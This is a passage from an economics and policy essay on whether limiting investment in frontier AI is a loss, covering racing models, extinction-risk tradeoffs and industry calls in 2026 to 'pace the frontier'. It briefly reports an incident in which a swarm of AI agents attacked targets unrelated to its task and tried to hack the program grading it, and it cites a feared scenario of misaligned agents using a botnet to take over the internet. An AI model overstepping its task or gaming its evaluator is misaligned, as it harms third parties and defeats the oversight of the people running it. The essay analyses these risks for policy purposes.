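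Genesis also depends on private developers, so it isn't an alternative to them. AI companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help. The agencies plan to apply AI to problems such as chronic disease, electricity grids and, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, the design of nuclear weapons components. If private investors stopped paying for new frontier models, Genesis would have fewer good models to use.

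Europe's plans come closer to replacing private infrastructure. In 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which European companies and researchers could use to train large models. By June, 76 groups had expressed interest in building them. But the €20 billion target combined public and private money and was spread over several years. The four American companies would spend that much in less than two weeks. Europe would also still need developers with the money and staff to use the computers.

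On present budgets, governments would replace almost none of the private money that a limit might drive away. But those budgets may be a poor guide, because governments have little reason to pay for something that companies are already building. Congress funded Apollo and Warp Speed after frightening events, and it might fund AI in the same way if AI investment collapsed and China kept building.

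The delay could still be long. NASA's budget peaked nine years after Sputnik. Operation Warp Speed took only months, but people were dying every day and the government knew it wanted a vaccine. A gradual fall in AI investment would be much easier to ignore, and some voters would welcome it.

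## Whether less investment in frontier AI would be a loss

The voters who would welcome a fall in AI investment might be right. If a limit on profits or control drives away $100 billion of investment and no government replaces it, society loses only if the money would have done more good than harm. People who make the incentive argument assume it would have. But in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed.

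### What a delay would cost

The best reason to regret lower investment in frontier AI is that people can die because of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would mean about six million more deaths.

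A limit on investment would probably cause far fewer deaths, because losing a tenth of the money wouldn't delay every cure by a year. Companies presumably fund their most promising work first, so the last tenth of spending should bring less than a tenth of the benefit. More computing power also can't speed up every step, since a model may identify a possible drug in an afternoon, but doctors still need years to find out whether it is safe.

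On the other hand, inventions usually benefit customers far more than inventors. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI is similar, investors who count only their own profits will invest too little, and each dollar they don't invest might have produced several dollars of benefits.

Weiss warns that unusual company structures may slow innovation and so harm society. This would be a harm only if the lost innovation were valuable, which is plausible for a startup that uses AI to read X-rays. It is much less certain for the companies building the most capable models, because some of their spending may only help them beat each other, and some of it may be dangerous.

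### Racing for one prize

Companies racing to make the same invention can spend more than is good for society, as Glenn Loury showed in 1979 and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980. Suppose the invention is worth 100, both to the winner and to society, and two companies each spend 60 trying to be first. The winner makes a profit of 40, but together the companies have spent 120 to produce something worth 100.

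Neither would plan this, since an even chance of winning 100 is worth only 50. But they could reach it in stages. Once each has spent 50, spending another 10 preserves its even chance of winning, while quitting guarantees that it gets nothing back.

Racing can be wasteful even when it is profitable. If each company spends only 40, each expects to make 10, and investors will fund both. But if one company could have made the invention just as quickly for 40, society has wasted the other 40. In Loury's model, too many companies enter the race because each considers its own chance of winning but ignores that it lowers everyone else's.

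The result depends on the winner's prize being as large as society's gain. If customers gained another 200 from the invention, spending 120 on it would be well worthwhile, even if spending 60 would be better. A second company may also produce the invention sooner or succeed where the first one fails.

Frontier AI has some features of a wasteful race. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If one company skipped its next model, customers could probably get something similar from a rival within months. So most of what the company would gain by building the model might be sales taken from rivals.

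Customers benefit from having several companies to choose from because competition lowers prices. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. These are good reasons to want several developers, but they don't show whether each should spend twice as much.

### Damage that shareholders don't pay for

Developers also have a reason to take risks that society wouldn't want, because they bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about as much as Anthropic when it listed, can release a model that would add $50 billion to its value but has a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose only what they own, so their expected loss is $30 billion, less than the $50 billion they would gain. Society's expected loss is $200 billion. Even if customers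 also gained $100 billion, the release would do more harm than good, but investors would still fund it.

Courts can deal with some smaller accidents by making companies pay. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The richest developers might be able to cover that. But he wants companies to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, so victims would bear the cost of other accidents. He accepts that liability isn't enough to ensure safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

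A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill founders and investors, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they may expect to gain far more from AI than most of the people they put at risk.

### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, consumption grows by 10% a year while AI is in use, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

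It should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. This happens when

value of a year of life = (growth rate / yearly risk) × yearly consumption

With Jones's numbers, the ratio in brackets is 10. He puts the present value of a year of life at about 6 times yearly consumption, which is less than 10, so society should start using AI. But this multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

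How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At a value of 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. At higher values, it adds less once they are rich. The model's formulas give very different answers:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
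|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Doubling the yearly risk to 2% lowers the ratio to 5, which is already less than 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all. The yearly risk is uncertain by much more than a factor of two.

Even unlimited wealth may not justify much danger. If risk aversion is 2, the same assumptions give life today a value of 6 and life with unlimited consumption a value of 7, so society should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get there. With risk aversion of 1, it would accept any chance short of certainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern in another model. When risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. It should tolerate much more if risk aversion is 1 or lower, and faster growth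 then makes a bigger difference.

Jones also finds that people should accept more danger if AI would lengthen their lives, since they are then exchanging one risk of death for another. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and AI would add 10. On average, they gain years of life as long as the chance of extinction is below 20%. But this counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay in curing diseases would not.

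A limit on investment would delay AI, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving it up. Even if AI could prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4% of the world's population. Counting all lives equally, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", which sounds like a larger reduction than that. But if companies spent the year waiting for money and then built the same models in the same way, the delay would cause those deaths without making AI safer.

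### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) gives another reason for delay. In its model, a powerful technology could spread through many industries, but nobody knows at first whether it will lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries won't be able to stop using it. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

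For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster each year. After three years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after five years to 4%. An industry that waited can then adopt it at much lower risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster. Suppose that adopting it a year early would bring a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, so adopting early is worthwhile. If the technology will soon be three times as powerful and the damage grows in proportion, the disaster would cause a loss of 300. The expected loss is then 15, more than the gain of 10, so it is better to wait.

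The result reverses if the damage is small or doesn't grow with the technology's power, since faster improvement then mostly means larger benefits. Waiting is also less useful if industries can easily switch back, or if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology widely. Amodei similarly argues that when people called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria, but thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

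In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage, much like the shareholders who gained from a dangerous release. But the model is about using a technology, and a company could keep investing in research while delaying its use. The model is therefore a stronger argument for restricting releases than for cutting developers' funding.

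### The industry asks to slow down

By September 2026 developers were making some of these arguments themselves. Three days before Amodei published his essay, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was already asking for help. Employees of frontier companies had also written an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to.

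Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, having developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

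Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept outside evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Nadella also expressed support. Nadella added that a handful of companies must not control the technology. David Sacks, another technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives.

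Mark Zuckerberg was more doubtful, implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down and pointing out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His argument is reasonable if each company can judge when its own models are safe and is able to wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

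President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to protect American dominance. But the White House later sponsored a voluntary accord that, in Amodei's view, encouraged steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

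The proposals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wants independent safety tests, with the government able to block dangerous models. He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can be used to help build its successor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, and it postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Representative Greg Casar thinks this is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

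OpenAI published its own proposal hours later. Altman wants to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, and to raise the limit as safety improves, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The next day, he told a conference that progress would accelerate again in 2027, and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knew of in the universe (ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026)). He could hold both views consistently, but the speech gave investors little reason to expect a slowdown.

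### Wanting more money and a slower pace

Anyone who calls for a slower pace is in effect rejecting the value premise in the form the incentive argument needs. If AI is advancing too fast, a limit on profits or control that slowed it a little might help. A company that has called for a slower pace can't consistently object to such a limit because it would slow AI down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic and xAI were raising large sums for expansion while their leaders backed a slower pace.

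A company can reply that investment also pays for safety work. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to security and safety, and was moving more than 100 other employees. A company with plenty of cash can afford to postpone a model, but one that is running out may have to release it early to satisfy customers and lenders. Some funding cuts could therefore make developers less careful.

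This is a good argument for letting a company have enough money to be cautious, but a less convincing defence of the present level of investment, because Anthropic apparently has far more money than it needs to cover the delay. The delay is also only partial, since smaller-scale research is continuing.

The other reply is that a limit on profits is a crude way to slow AI. It could cut spending on security and medical research as well as on more powerful models, and it might hardly affect Alphabet, which pays for most of its data centres from its own earnings. A compulsory waiting period would control the pace directly. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that less investment would be bad because it would slow AI. The reply also has little bearing on whether investors or founders should be in charge, since an independent board could observe the same waiting period.

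Critics suspect Anthropic of a more selfish motive, which is to slow its rivals while it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are causing a dangerous race, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Freedom Bunker cites Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company and fears that the largest developers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce those rules. Amodei's motives don't affect whether the pace is too fast, but they are a good reason for someone else to draft the law.

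### Staying at the front

Amodei's best argument for continuing to compete is that a company near the front can influence how the others behave. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits have cited a practice, the other companies almost always become more interested in it. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

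Suppose a careless company leads the race, and its models carry a 15% chance of catastrophe. A careful company, whose models carry a 5% chance, joins and has an even chance of overtaking it. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall to 10%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 16%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

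Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that even its own safety standards are inadequate. He also points out that Amodei admits a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic doesn't need to outspend everyone to influence other companies.

The example also shows why both companies need to slow down. Limiting only the careful company makes the careless one more likely to win, while limiting both can give them less reason to hurry without changing their chances. So the fear of handing the lead to a worse company is a strong objection to limiting Anthropic or OpenAI alone, but a weak one to a law that covers all American developers. In the six weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, Google released four new frontier models.

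An American law wouldn't apply to Chinese developers, and Amodei says a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States. He wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He puts the lead at no more than 6–12 months in most cases.

How long that lead would last under a limit depends on how much the limit slows American companies. Suppose the lead is nine months and China continues at its present speed. The lead would last seven and a half years if American progress slowed by a tenth, but only 18 months if it slowed by half. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models, though they might also attract investors and researchers who had left American companies. A mild limit therefore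 seems much less dangerous than people who talk of a race suggest.

It is also unclear how dangerous it would be to lose the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model may not bring military dominance, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

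If a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei fears, the American government has good reason to make sure frontier AI is funded, but that doesn't mean private owners should control it. The government also feared losing a race when it built the atomic bomb, and it kept control of decisions about the bomb even though private companies did much of the work.
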